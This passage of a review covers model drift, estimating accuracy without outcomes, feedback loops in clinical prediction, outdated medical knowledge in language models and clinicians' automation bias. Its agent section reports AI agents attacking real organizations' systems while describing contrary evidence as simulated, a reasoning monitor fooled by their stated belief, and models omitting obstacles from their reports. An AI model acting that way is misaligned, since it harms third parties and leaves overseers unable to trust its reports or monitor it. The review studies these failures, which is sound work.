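Retraining without new outcomes has limits too. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) examines the common assumption that patients with the same record have the same risk everywhere. It proves that this assumption does not guarantee successful learning, even if the old and new records are also similar, or if instead some rule works well in both settings. One popular method gives more weight to old patients who resemble the new ones. The paper presents pairs of problems that look identical until the outcomes arrive, where this method greatly improves learning in one and badly harms it in the other.

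A hospital that already has a model may only want to know how accurate it is now. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, showed that this is in general just as hard as finding the best model for the new patients. Even someone who knew everything about the old patients and had all the new records, but not their outcomes, could not work out the accuracy of an arbitrary model. They would also need assumptions that fix the probability of each outcome for each new record.

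Changed data can show that a model is wrong if one of two common assumptions holds. Under covariate shift, patients with the same record have the same risk as before, and no entirely new kinds of record appear. Under label shift, death becomes more or less common, but the mix of records stays the same among patients who die and among those who survive.

These assumptions can lead to very different conclusions from the same data. Suppose the number of alerts at hospital A rises from 200 to 280 per 1,000 patients. Under covariate shift, 30 percent of the patients with an alert die, as before, so 84 alerts are correct. Label shift requires a different calculation. Previously, 60 percent of those who died and about 16 percent of survivors had a high marker. To produce 280 high markers in those proportions, 280 patients must die, and 168 of the alerts, or 60 percent, are correct. The surge in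 Epic's sepsis alerts in 2020 left hospitals with a similar uncertainty. (The overall error rates are almost equal here, at 23.2 and 22.4 percent, so a hospital that looked only at those would miss the difference.)

### When estimates without outcomes work

Accuracy estimates can still be good when their assumptions hold. Garg and colleagues developed a simple method that estimates a model's accuracy from its confidence scores. If the model was right in 90 percent of old cases, the method finds the cutoff that 90 percent of the scores for those cases exceed. If only 80 percent of new scores exceed that cutoff, it estimates the new accuracy at 80 percent. Across several collections of images and text, its estimates were two to four times more accurate than those of earlier methods. But the method would still give the same estimate for hospitals A and B, and Garg and colleagues acknowledge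 that it must fail for some kinds of shift.

More recent methods estimate accuracy better but still depend on assumptions. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, adjust a model's confidence separately for each class, because models tend to be overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones. They tested their tool, MOVAL, in 6,572 settings. It reduced estimation error by 43 percent in real-world classification and by more than half in outlining structures in images. They focused on changes in how images are made, such as a different scanner, which are a favorable case because they change the image but not the patient's disease.

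*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) combines the first model's predictions with those of a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data, and uses the result as a substitute for the true answers. This can expose mistakes that only the first model makes, but if neither model had data on the new drug, both could be wrong about hospital B.

Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, measured what happens when the assumption is wrong. They used a model that predicts which customers will leave a music-streaming service. Recorded activity can fall because people listen less, which makes them more likely to leave, or because the computer fails to match customers with their listening data and enters zeros. The team simulated both problems and compared the estimated F1 score, which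 combines missed cases and false alarms on a scale from 0 to 1, with the true score. The table gives the average error in the estimate.

| What changed | Assuming no change in performance | Assuming customers changed | Assuming the recording changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Half the records lost their activity data | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

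Each method worked well only for the change it assumed. When both changes happened together, assuming that performance had stayed the same worked better.

Leest and colleagues therefore suggest tracking faults in the data system directly and reproducing them in old cases with known outcomes. In tests with simulated faults, separating the two causes generally improved the estimates. A surgeon similarly separates causes by touching bone, which reveals equipment errors but not brain shift. Leest and colleagues' method only works for changes that leave some trace in the data, so it would not detect the effect of the new drug.

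### What the cameras cannot measure

Navigation has the same problem when it relies on cameras alone, because they track the pointer and the head clamp but not the brain. Suppose two patients' heads stay still, but one patient's brain sinks by 10 mm. The camera readings could be identical, so no analysis of them would reveal the difference. Ultrasound can reveal it because it images the brain.

The surgeon also has the advantage that the brain's position is a fact about the present. Some AI systems report present facts too. If a program looks for bleeding in the brain, a radiologist can check its result the same day by reading the scan. But a prediction of death or disease is about something that has not happened yet.

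QRISK3, which British doctors use when deciding whether to prescribe statins, is an extreme case because it predicts cardiovascular disease over ten years. The table compares how long people have to wait to learn the actual outcome.

| What the system shows or predicts | How people find out | Typical wait |
|---|---|---|
| Position of a vessel on the brain surface | Touching it with the pointer | Seconds |
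| Position of deeper tissue | Ultrasound | About 5 minutes |
| Position of deeper tissue | Intraoperative MRI | Often an hour or more |
| Whether a customer will leave | A period of inactivity | Until that period ends |
| Whether a borrower will default | Repayment records | Months |
| Cardiovascular disease within ten years | Medical records | Up to ten years |

Doctors can partly check a ten-year prediction of heart attack and stroke risk before the ten years are up by counting the cases so far. A full check has to use patients who received their scores a decade ago, when treatment may have been different. For some patients, doctors never learn whether a prediction was right. If a model rates someone's cancer risk as low and the doctor therefore orders no biopsy, a small tumor may never be found.

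### When acting on a prediction changes the outcome

Surgeons cause much of the brain shift that makes their scans outdated. But after a resection has moved a blood vessel, the surgeon can usually still touch the vessel and measure the scan's error. A doctor who acts on a prediction, however, may prevent the event that would have tested it.

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. When the model predicts a high risk, staff give fluids and a steroid. Suppose it gives 100 patients a 40 percent risk, and treatment then halves that risk. Only 20 patients develop low blood pressure, so the model seems to have predicted twice the true risk. The result would be the same if the true risk had been 20 percent all along and the treatment had done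 nothing. Even a complete record of outcomes would therefore not show whether the model was useful or inaccurate.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. Lenert, Matheny and Walsh argued in 2019 that useful medical models are especially vulnerable to this. The better a model and the treatments it prompts are at preventing harm, the faster the model will appear to get worse. A hospital that judged models by accuracy alone might switch off one that was helping to prevent harm.

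A model retrained on the 100 patients would predict a 20 percent risk for similar patients, and doctors might then stop treating them. Perdomo and colleagues worked out when repeated retraining settles at a performatively stable point, where the predictions match the outcomes that follow from acting on them.

A stable model can still lead to poor care. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) describes a patient whose risk is 50 percent without treatment and 10 percent with full treatment. If doctors treat in proportion to the score, the score might settle at 30 percent. The patient then gets milder treatment than a 50 percent risk would justify, but the score looks perfect because the resulting risk is also 30 percent. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives a mathematical example in which methods that search for a stable point arrive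 at the worst possible one.

Predictions can also make themselves come true. In another example from Balcarcel and colleagues, a model predicts a 9 percent chance of survival for patients with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. Doctors reserve a machine that adds oxygen to the blood for patients with at least a 10 percent chance, so the patients at 9 percent go without it and die. After retraining, the model predicts that similar patients have no chance of survival. The predictions would match the outcomes, although some of the patients might have survived on the machine.

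Past treatment can distort a model before anyone uses it. *The Risks of Risk Assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that gave pneumonia patients with asthma a low risk of death, probably because such patients had received intensive hospital care. If a doctor had sent these patients home based on that prediction, they would have lost the care that kept their risk low.

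### Random audits and withheld alerts

When the ground truth already exists, a hospital can audit a random sample of cases. For a program that looks for bleeding in the brain, a radiologist could reread some scans without seeing the program's answer. The sample must include scans that the program called normal, because auditing only the alerts would never reveal a missed bleed. Finding rare mistakes requires a large sample. If 5 of 1,000 scans reported as normal contain a bleed, an audit of 100 has only about a 41 percent chance of including at least one of them. Audits also take specialists' time, and for some diseases they would require giving healthy people an unpleasant or risky test.

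An audit cannot show what would have happened without an alert once the alert has changed a patient's treatment. To find out, a hospital has to withhold some alerts at random. In the blood-pressure example, it could withhold them for 50 of the 100 high-risk patients. If 20 of those 50 deteriorate, compared with 10 of the other 50, the model was right and the alerts helped. In that case, ten people suffered a complication that an alert could have prevented. If 10 deteriorate in each group, the model overestimated the risk and the alerts did nothing. A real trial would need more patients to rule out chance.

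Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues propose withholding scores from a small random group of patients, called a holdout set, and retraining the model only on them. The hospital cannot instead use patients who had a score but no treatment, because doctors had reasons for not treating them. They proved that, in a large enough population, using a holdout set causes less total harm than never updating the model or retraining it on everyone. The proof assumes that risks change gradually, that more accurate scores lead to better care, and that going without a score is acceptable for every patient.

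They apply the idea to a score that helps doctors decide which pregnant women should take aspirin to prevent pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure. For 400,000 pregnancies over five years, they estimate that the best holdout set would contain about 10,300 women, or 2.6 percent. A second method gave about 13,300. They lacked the score's original data and used published figures and artificial data instead, so these numbers show only the rough scale.

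*Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (Chislett, Aslett and colleagues, 2024), co-written by two members of that team, examines whether withholding scores is acceptable. Patients in a holdout set can still receive any treatment, but their doctors have less information. Asking for volunteers respects patients' choices, but volunteers may differ from other patients, which would bias the new model. Choosing patients at random avoids that bias only if the hospital does not ask for consent. Withholding scores from whole hospitals or regions gives neighbors the same care, but makes care depend on where people live.

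Chislett and colleagues find a holdout set easier to defend for SPARRA, a Scottish model that predicts emergency admissions over the next year. Doctors have time to notice a problem without the score, which is only one of many things they consider. They call withholding the Epic sepsis model's scores a "gross violation" of research ethics, even with consent, because sepsis can kill quickly and the patients are too vulnerable to consent freely.

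Their objection is strongest if the alerts help patients. They assume that a model in use is accurate enough to improve care, but Epic's first model missed most sepsis cases at Michigan. When nobody knows whether alerts help, giving them to everyone is also an experiment, but one without a comparison group. Chislett and colleagues accept that hospitals may be uncertain about this when they first introduce a model. That is probably the best time for a randomized trial, perhaps with some wards receiving alerts and others not. Balcarcel and colleagues warn that trials can take several years, by which time the model may be out of date.

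Researchers can also try to calculate the untreated risk without withholding treatment. Lenert and colleagues recommend including treatments in the model, but Sperrin, Jenkins and colleagues reply in *Explicit causal reasoning is needed to prevent prognostic models being victims* that this is not enough. An example from van Geloven and colleagues supports them. A New Zealand model gives a 75-year-old smoker who takes blood-pressure medication a 15 percent risk of cardiovascular disease within five years. Changing the entry to "no medication" lowers the predicted risk to 11 percent, but stopping the medication would not protect her. People who take it probably had worse health to begin with, in ways the model does not include.

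Sperrin and colleagues therefore want models that estimate what would happen to the same patient with and without treatment. Such models need detailed records of who received treatment and why, and their estimates may be wrong if doctors acted on something they did not record. For an urgent condition such as sepsis, accepting that risk may still be better than withholding an alert that is known to work.

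## Language models with outdated knowledge or a mistaken view of their surroundings

Most of the hospital models described so far predict one outcome from a fixed list of inputs. A large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, answers questions on almost any subject, and its information may be current on one subject and years old on another. It learns by predicting the next word in a vast collection of text. That collection ends at some date, called the training cutoff, and any information about later events must come from another source.

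Many models can now search the web, read documents and carry out tasks on a computer. This often gives them fresh evidence that their stored knowledge or view of the situation is wrong, but they don't always use it well.

### What one cutoff date leaves out

Developers usually give a single cutoff date for a whole model. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024), an early study, showed that this date can be misleading. It distinguishes the reported cutoff from the effective cutoff, the date of the version of a source that best matches what the model learned.

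To find the effective cutoff for Wikipedia, the researchers took about 5,000 heavily edited pages and collected a version of each for every month from April 2016 to April 2023. They then measured how well several models predicted the text of each version, using a quantity called perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the probability the model gave to word i of an N-word text. If it gave every word a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity would be 20. A lower perplexity means the text is more familiar to the model, so the month with the lowest average marks the effective cutoff.

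Models trained only on a collection called the Pile best matched Wikipedia versions from around March 2020, the date of the Wikipedia copy in that collection. Another model, RedPajama, was trained on data that included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023, but it best matched versions from mid-2019. Recent crawls of the web contain many old copies of Wikipedia pages, and the software that removes duplicates often misses copies that differ slightly. More than 80 percent of the Wikipedia documents in RedPajama's data were versions from before 2023.

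The effective cutoff can therefore differ by subject, depending on how many old copies of each source remain. Cheng and colleagues give the example of someone seeking tax advice from a model whose reported cutoff is 2023 but whose knowledge of the tax code dates from 2022. The models they tested are now old, and developers may have cleaned their data better since. The method also measures familiarity with wording more directly than knowledge of facts. A model that best predicts the 2019 version of a page could still have learned a fact that an editor added in 2022.

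Asking a model for its knowledge cutoff doesn't solve the problem. *LLMLagBench* (2025) compares the cutoff dates developers give with the models' own answers and with estimates from a test of the models' knowledge. For some models, the test found two points where the results changed.

| Model | Developer's date | Model's own answer | Test's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | August 2023 | 2021 | April 2023 and August 2023 |
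| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | April 2024 | September 2022 | September 2023 and March 2024 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023 and December 2024 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | None given | September 2023 | July 2024 |

All four models gave a date that was too early. One likely reason is that people keep writing about a month for years afterward, so the training data contains relatively little about the last months before the cutoff. An early date is safer than a late one, but a user who relied on it would still misjudge the extent of the model's knowledge.

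### Knowing what year it is

A model also needs the present date to judge how old its knowledge is. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) tested models' estimates of the current year with two kinds of task. After fine-tuning, a later stage of training on example answers, the estimates were within one year of the models' data cutoff on both. People may still be using a model much more than a year after its cutoff.

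Putting today's date in a model's instructions may not be enough to bring it up to date. The study distinguishes the year a model gives when asked from the year implied by the associations it learned from ordinary text. Existing methods for updating the stated year had little effect on the implied year. A model might therefore correctly answer that it is 2026 and still treat a guideline from 2024 as the newest one.

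### Answers from superseded medical guidelines

Medicine is a good test of outdated knowledge because professional societies publish guidelines with dates and later replace them. In *Facts Fade Fast*, Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) collected 512 questions on which the medical consensus had changed. All eight language models they tested relied on outdated knowledge for some of their answers.

*Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) measures how often this happens, using 721 multiple-choice questions about differences between old and new versions of guidelines. Each question has five options: the current recommendation, the outdated one, two plausible wrong answers and "I don't know". The table gives the percentage of answers of each kind for five of the models. Rows may not add up to 100 because of rounding and invalid answers.

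| Model | Current | Outdated | Other wrong answer | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 71 | 15 | 3 | 3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 71 | 17 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 45 | 8 | 2 | 37 |
| MedGemma-27B | 54 | 16 | 6 | 24 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55 | 25 | 14 | 6 |

If the models had guessed at random when they didn't know the answer, about a third of their wrong answers would have been the outdated recommendation. For GPT-5, 84 percent were. Most of its mistakes were therefore recommendations that had once been correct, which are harder for a doctor to spot than nonsense. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a confident explanation makes this even harder, because the model can support the old advice with evidence that was valid under the earlier standard.

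GPT-5 chose "I don't know" for only 2.5 percent of the questions, so its answers gave little warning, as can also happen with the confidence scores of clinical models. GPT-4o chose it far more often and gave half as many outdated answers, but also many fewer correct ones. Because "I don't know" is a different answer from "this was the advice in 2022, and it may have changed", neither result shows how often a model would warn a patient in an ordinary conversation that its information might be out of date.

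To give that second answer, a model has to connect a recommendation with a date, which the same study suggests models do badly. Guan and colleagues asked models whether a statement agreed with the most recent guideline as of each year from 2000 to 2026. A model that dated the recommendations correctly would accept the old one until the year of the revision and the new one from then on. GPT-5 did so in only 3.6 percent of cases. In 78 percent, its answers followed no consistent pattern from year to year. The published percentages are consistent with a sample of only 55 cases, but the result is too poor for chance to explain.

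Accuracy on current guidelines was also gradually lower for newer ones, without a sharp drop at the cutoff. The researchers think newer guidelines appear less often in the training data because fewer people have cited them so far. A warning shown only for questions about events after the cutoff would therefore miss many outdated answers about the years just before it.

### When the model has the newer document

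Giving a model web search can replace stale training data with stale or conflicting input, because a search may return the current guideline, last decade's guideline and a blog post about either. Guan and colleagues tested GPT-5 with two sets of research tools. Its accuracy on current guidelines rose from 79.7 to 85.3 percent with one set and fell to 76.6 percent with the other. (GPT-5 had scored only 70.7 percent without tools in the main test, so a change of a few points may mean little.) In one failure that the team examined, the model found the right guideline but still answered wrongly, which they attribute mainly to conflicting documents from the same search.

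Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, gave the model the evidence directly, so it did not have to search for it. Their test, ChronoEvo, contains 1,709 changes to recommendations in clinical guidelines. For each change, the model was given the old recommendation and evidence from the updated guideline, and was asked what doctors should now do. Another model, GPT-5, then judged whether the answer recognized the change, was clinically correct and fully included the new guidance.

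| Model | Recognized the change | Clinically correct | Fully included the new guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 94.1% | 84.1% | 59.6% |
| MedGemma-27B | 94.1% | 82.6% | 60.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |

GPT-5.6 Sol was the best of the 14 models tested, though OpenAI has since released stronger models. It almost always detected that the advice had changed, but it left out or misstated part of the change in about a fifth of its answers. For example, if a new guideline recommends a drug for people over 65 with healthy kidneys, a model that recommends it for everyone over 65 has detected the update but could still harm a patient with kidney disease.

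The models rarely just repeated the old advice. Qwen3-4B, which the team studied in most detail, kept outdated content in 5.9 percent of its answers. The rate rose to 10.7 percent when the new guideline had changed only the strength of a recommendation or the confidence in it. When the researchers told the model to put the updated evidence first, outdated content fell to 4.3 percent of answers and clinical correctness rose from 80.2 to 82.6 percent. The share of complete answers barely changed, from 58.5 to 59.3 percent. An instruction to trust the newer source can therefore help with a conflict between documents, but it does not make the model use the newer source more thoroughly.

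Some of the incomplete answers were probably harmless. Longer recommendations were harder to include in full, as one would expect of any summary. But two doctors reviewed 300 of Qwen3-4B's answers without seeing GPT-5's verdicts and judged 144 incomplete, of which 61 were clinically wrong. The sample deliberately included extra cases of certain kinds, so its rates don't apply to the whole test.

ChronoEvo included both the old and the new recommendation on the page, so it did not purely test the model's memory against a document. This probably resembles real use fairly well, since a web search often returns both versions. A program that looks up guidelines for doctors could reduce the risk by showing the relevant passage and its date beside the model's answer, so that a missing condition is easier to notice.

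### Agents that took real systems for a simulation

A language model can also work as an agent, taking a long series of actions on a computer and seeing the result of each. An agent can have current medical or technical knowledge and still be wrong about its surroundings. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September 2026 by Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, examines four such cases, all from security tests. The models had been told they were working in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected to the real internet, and they acted against real organizations' systems.

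In July, Anthropic suggested that the models did this because they believed they were in a simulation, as they usually wrote in their reasoning. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had seen considerable evidence that they were not, and had tended to interpret it in ways that let them continue.

The evidence is clearest for Claude Mythos 5. The investigators showed each tool result the model had received to a separate copy of the model, without the rest of the history. These copies judged 79 percent of the results to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model's reasoning clearly treated new evidence as a sign of the real internet in only 1 percent of its actions. In 72 percent it described what it saw as part of the simulation, and in 27 percent it did not address the question.

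Part of this gap may come from the method, because a direct question draws attention to something an agent might miss while working on a task, but that can't explain the 72 percent. If both sets of figures cover the same results, at least half of those results looked real to a fresh copy but simulated to the working model.

The misjudgment also grew with time. The investigators paused a replay of the run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after it settled on its plan, it acknowledged this in up to 88 percent of answers. Within about 180 more actions, the figure dropped to around 15 percent, even though evidence that the systems were real kept building up.

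A surgeon who sees a blood vessel where the screen shows none could make a similar mistake by deciding that the patient must have unusual anatomy. The next mismatch would then seem to confirm that explanation. The surgeon can see the evidence of brain shift but weighs it wrongly.

More checking does not always help. An unreleased Anthropic research model spent a long time testing whether the internet it had reached was real, and concluded that it was inside a complete replica. A separate copy of the model judged that 66 percent of the evidence from those tests pointed to a real system, while the first had counted only 31 percent that way. When the investigators replayed this stage, the model reached the same wrong conclusion 75 percent of the time. A landmark check leaves less room for this kind of reasoning because the surgeon knows before touching the bone what the screen should show.

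A model may also notice a mismatch and act no differently. At one point in the Mythos 5 run, when investigators added signs that the system was real, the share of replays in which the model noted that its target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 percent, but the model went ahead about as often as before. When they instead added a line stating outright that the system was live on the public internet, the model dropped its original plan every time, although in 22 percent of replays it searched for a simulated way to do the same thing.

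They also tried reminding the model to deal only with the systems named in its task. It stopped in 90 percent of replays when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in only 40 percent when three turns of its own work came in between. A warning at the start of a long task may therefore have little effect by the end, just as a landmark check before draping cannot show that the display is still accurate hours later.

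Giving the research model an acceptable way to stop made a large difference. The investigators told it that it could end the task without penalty if a fault in its environment had made the task impossible. In replays from the point where its assigned target had gone offline, it always stopped within four turns. In replays from the point where it was debating whether the internet was real, it stopped within ten turns 40 percent of the time. The FDA's advice similarly lets surgeons set aside a display that looks wrong without first explaining why.

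A correct view of the surroundings is not enough by itself. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise and almost never questioned this. (The fourth case involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic has not yet studied in the same depth.)

It is unclear whether Mythos 5 held the view it expressed. It acknowledged possible harm in 27 percent of answers when the investigators described the question as a private note, compared with 13 percent otherwise. Measurements of the model's internal activity gave weak signs of unstated doubt, which Anthropic considers inconclusive. If the doubts were real, the model erred in reporting the evidence as well as in weighing it.

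This matters for monitoring because some monitors depend on what a model writes. Anthropic tested new software that reads a model's reasoning after the fact and looks for sabotage or extreme recklessness. The software would have caught the other cases Anthropic examined closely, but it missed the Mythos 5 case because it treated as true the model's statement that everything was simulated. An error map trained on the same scans as the registration it checks can fail in the same way. A record of network connections would have been better evidence because it doesn't depend on the model's output.

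When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 case in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with roughly 30 percent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after stating that their environment was simulated, which was true this time, so the test can't measure how often they would mistake a real system for a simulated one. Anthropic was also investigating its own products and used AI to classify much of the evidence. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, has agreed to investigate the incidents independently.

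### Obstacles that the model did not mention

An agent may also fail to report a problem it runs into. Suppose someone asks for a summary of three files and one of them is missing. If the agent summarizes the other two and doesn't mention the third, the result may look complete. The user then has no reason to look for the missing file and may make a decision without it.

OpenAI found omissions of this kind in two models it released in November 2026. According to *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new models scored about the same as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most tests of such behavior and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. The accompanying safety report, *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), calls this "blocker deception", though an omission alone does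 not show an intention to deceive.

The surgical equivalent would be an assistant who sees that someone has knocked the reference star and says only that the system is ready. The surgeon could still discover the error by touching a landmark, but would have less reason to check.

OpenAI reduced the omissions substantially by adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent. This remedy is easy to apply, and it suggests that the models can often report an obstacle when asked. But it protects only people who use a product with such instructions, and some omissions remain. For simple obstacles, the software around the model could report them instead. A failed attempt to open a file leaves a record on the computer, so the software could list every such failure beside the finished work, whether or not the model mentions it.

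## How clinicians respond when the system is wrong

Software can flag an unusual scan or list an agent's failed steps, but a warning is useful only if somebody notices it and acts differently. Researchers can't deliberately mislead doctors who are treating real patients, so experiments on this question use artificial skulls, cadavers, written cases and virtual patients. These experiments show how people make mistakes under test conditions, but not how often patients are harmed.

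### Whether surgeons check the display

Dietrich Manzey, a psychologist in Berlin, studies navigation as a form of automation, in which a computer takes over part of the surgeon's task. *Automation in Surgery* (Bahner-Heyne, Roettger and colleagues, 2009) reports his group's survey of 213 German surgeons who used navigation in neurosurgery and three other specialties. About 81 percent said they repeatedly checked the system during long operations. But 42, about a fifth, said they did not check it again after initial calibration, and seven did not check it even before a critical step. Fifteen (7 percent) said they would follow the display if it conflicted with their own judgment.

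The survey came eight years before the FDA advised surgeons to recheck accuracy throughout an operation, so habits may have improved since. But people tend to describe their own habits as better than they are. Most of the surgeons were confident they would quickly notice a malfunction, and only ten expressed doubts.

An experiment with an overlay in the surgical view suggests that this confidence may be misplaced. In *Surgeons blinded by enhanced navigation* (Dixon, Daly and colleagues, 2013), 32 surgeons used an endoscope to find a target in a cadaver. For 15 of them, the computer drew the outlines of important anatomy over the video. The researchers had placed two unexpected things, a serious surgical complication and a loose screw, in plain view near the target. Twelve of the 17 surgeons with the ordinary video noticed at least one of them, compared with only one of the 15 with the overlay.

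The overlay also made the surgeons more accurate. Their median distance from the target was 2.1 mm with it and 4.1 mm without it. The overlay was correctly aligned, so the experiment did not test whether surgeons would notice a wrong display. But a surgeon who overlooks a screw beside the target could also overlook a blood vessel that lies a few millimeters from where the overlay shows it.

### A drill that stops by itself

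Most navigation systems only give information. Manzey's group and surgeons in Leipzig tested a more automated kind, which stops the surgeon's drill at the edge of a safe area marked on the scan. Fourteen medical students and new doctors drilled infected bone from behind the ear of an artificial skull, close to a large vein and the nerve that moves the face. Each did the operation once with the system and once without it.

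| Measure | Without the system | With the system |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the operation | 64 minutes | 100 minutes |
| Operations with an injury to the vein | 3 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| Workload, as rated by participants (0 to 20) | 9.3 | 13.5 |
| Frustration (0 to 20) | 6.4 | 15.0 |
| Time to react to a sound while drilling | 1.04 seconds | 1.15 seconds |
| Correct answers to three questions about the anatomy | 1.6 | 1.0 |

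The system may have prevented injuries, although a difference of three injuries could be due to chance. Participants' heart rates also rose less with it. Their lower score on anatomy suggests that they paid less attention to the patient, but they judged the drill's distance from nearby structures equally well with or without the system.

Much of the extra time and frustration came from false alarms. The drill also stopped when the camera lost sight of it, and participants had to look up from the microscope and study the screen to tell this from a real warning. The scan was never misaligned, so these results don't show whether participants would have noticed an error like brain shift.

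*Impact of image-guided surgery on surgeons' performance*, a wider review by Luz, Strauss and Manzey (2017), also distinguishes systems that only inform the surgeon from those that intervene. Both kinds seem to make surgery safer. Systems that only inform also seem to shorten operations and reduce workload, whereas those that intervene can lengthen operations and increase workload. The German survey is less favorable to systems that only inform, because surgeons reported less effort and stress but more mental demand and time pressure, with no overall change in workload.

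Alarm fatigue is the tendency to respond more slowly or less carefully after many false or unimportant alarms. The drill experiment measured a burden that can cause alarm fatigue, but not the fatigue itself, because nobody can ignore a drill that has stopped. A message on a screen is much easier to dismiss, and Michigan's nurses had more sepsis alerts than they felt able to handle. Manzey's group suggested replacing the forced stop with a sound or a slower drill. Either would interrupt surgeons less but would also be easier to ignore when the danger was real. Showing the reason for each stop where the surgeon is already looking might save time without weakening the protection.

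### Faulty advice from AI

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants reviewed descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure. They judged how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Without AI, they were right 73 percent of the time.

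They then saw predictions from an AI model. In half of these cases, the researchers used a model they had deliberately biased. One version, for instance, gave everyone aged 80 or over a high likelihood of pneumonia. About half of the clinicians also saw an explanation with each prediction, a heatmap of the areas of the X-ray the model had relied on. The table shows the change in the clinicians' accuracy, in percentage points.

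| Predictions shown | Without heatmaps | With heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that the heatmaps gave clues to the bias by highlighting irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Even so, the improvement of about two points was not statistically significant. Given the uncertainty, heatmaps might have undone more than half of the harm or made it slightly worse. A heatmap is also a poor warning because it shows only which parts of the image influenced the model, and the clinician has to work out that they were the wrong parts.

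Neurosurgeons gained little from a similar explanation. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 percent with an AI prediction, and to 88.5 percent when the program also marked the areas of the scan that the prediction was based on. The second gain was not significant. The AI helped on average, so the result is weak evidence on whether explanations would protect neurosurgeons from a faulty model.

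The largest effect comes from mammography. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product but that the researchers had written. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from 80 to 20 percent among inexperienced radiologists, from 81 to 25 percent among moderately experienced ones and from 82 to 46 percent among the most experienced.

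This design resembles the use of an AI model that works well at first and then becomes outdated, because the radiologists had good reason to trust the system by the time it began to fail. However, the change was more abrupt than most drift, and users might soon stop trusting a real product that was wrong in 30 percent of cases.

### Doctors misled by language models

A language model can give a wrong diagnosis and argue for it fluently. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomized trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 doctors in the trial had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. They diagnosed six fictitious patients and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of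 the six recommendations.

Doctors given error-free recommendations scored 84.9 percent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3 percent for those given faulty advice on three of the six patients. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. The score covers all six patients, so the loss on the three with faulty advice was probably larger. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* adds that only about 70 percent of the participants consulted the model, which would also make the measured effect smaller.

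The doctors were still susceptible to the system's errors after training. The training may have helped, but everyone in the trial had received it, so there was no untrained group for comparison.

A trial in Spain found a smaller and less certain effect. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with virtual patients. In randomly chosen consultations, an AI assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses. The doctors included the correct diagnosis among their top three in 74.6 percent of cases with the assistant and 62.3 percent without it.

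The assistant also ran in the background when doctors couldn't see it, so their diagnoses could be compared with and without its advice. When its main suggestion was wrong, doctors who saw it gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8 percent of the time. Doctors who did not see it made the same mistake 38.8 percent of the time, because a case that misleads a computer often misleads a person too. Counting how often doctors agree with wrong advice would therefore greatly exaggerate its influence. The difference of 17 points was not statistically significant, and 13 doctors are too few to settle whether seeing the suggestion made the mistake more likely.

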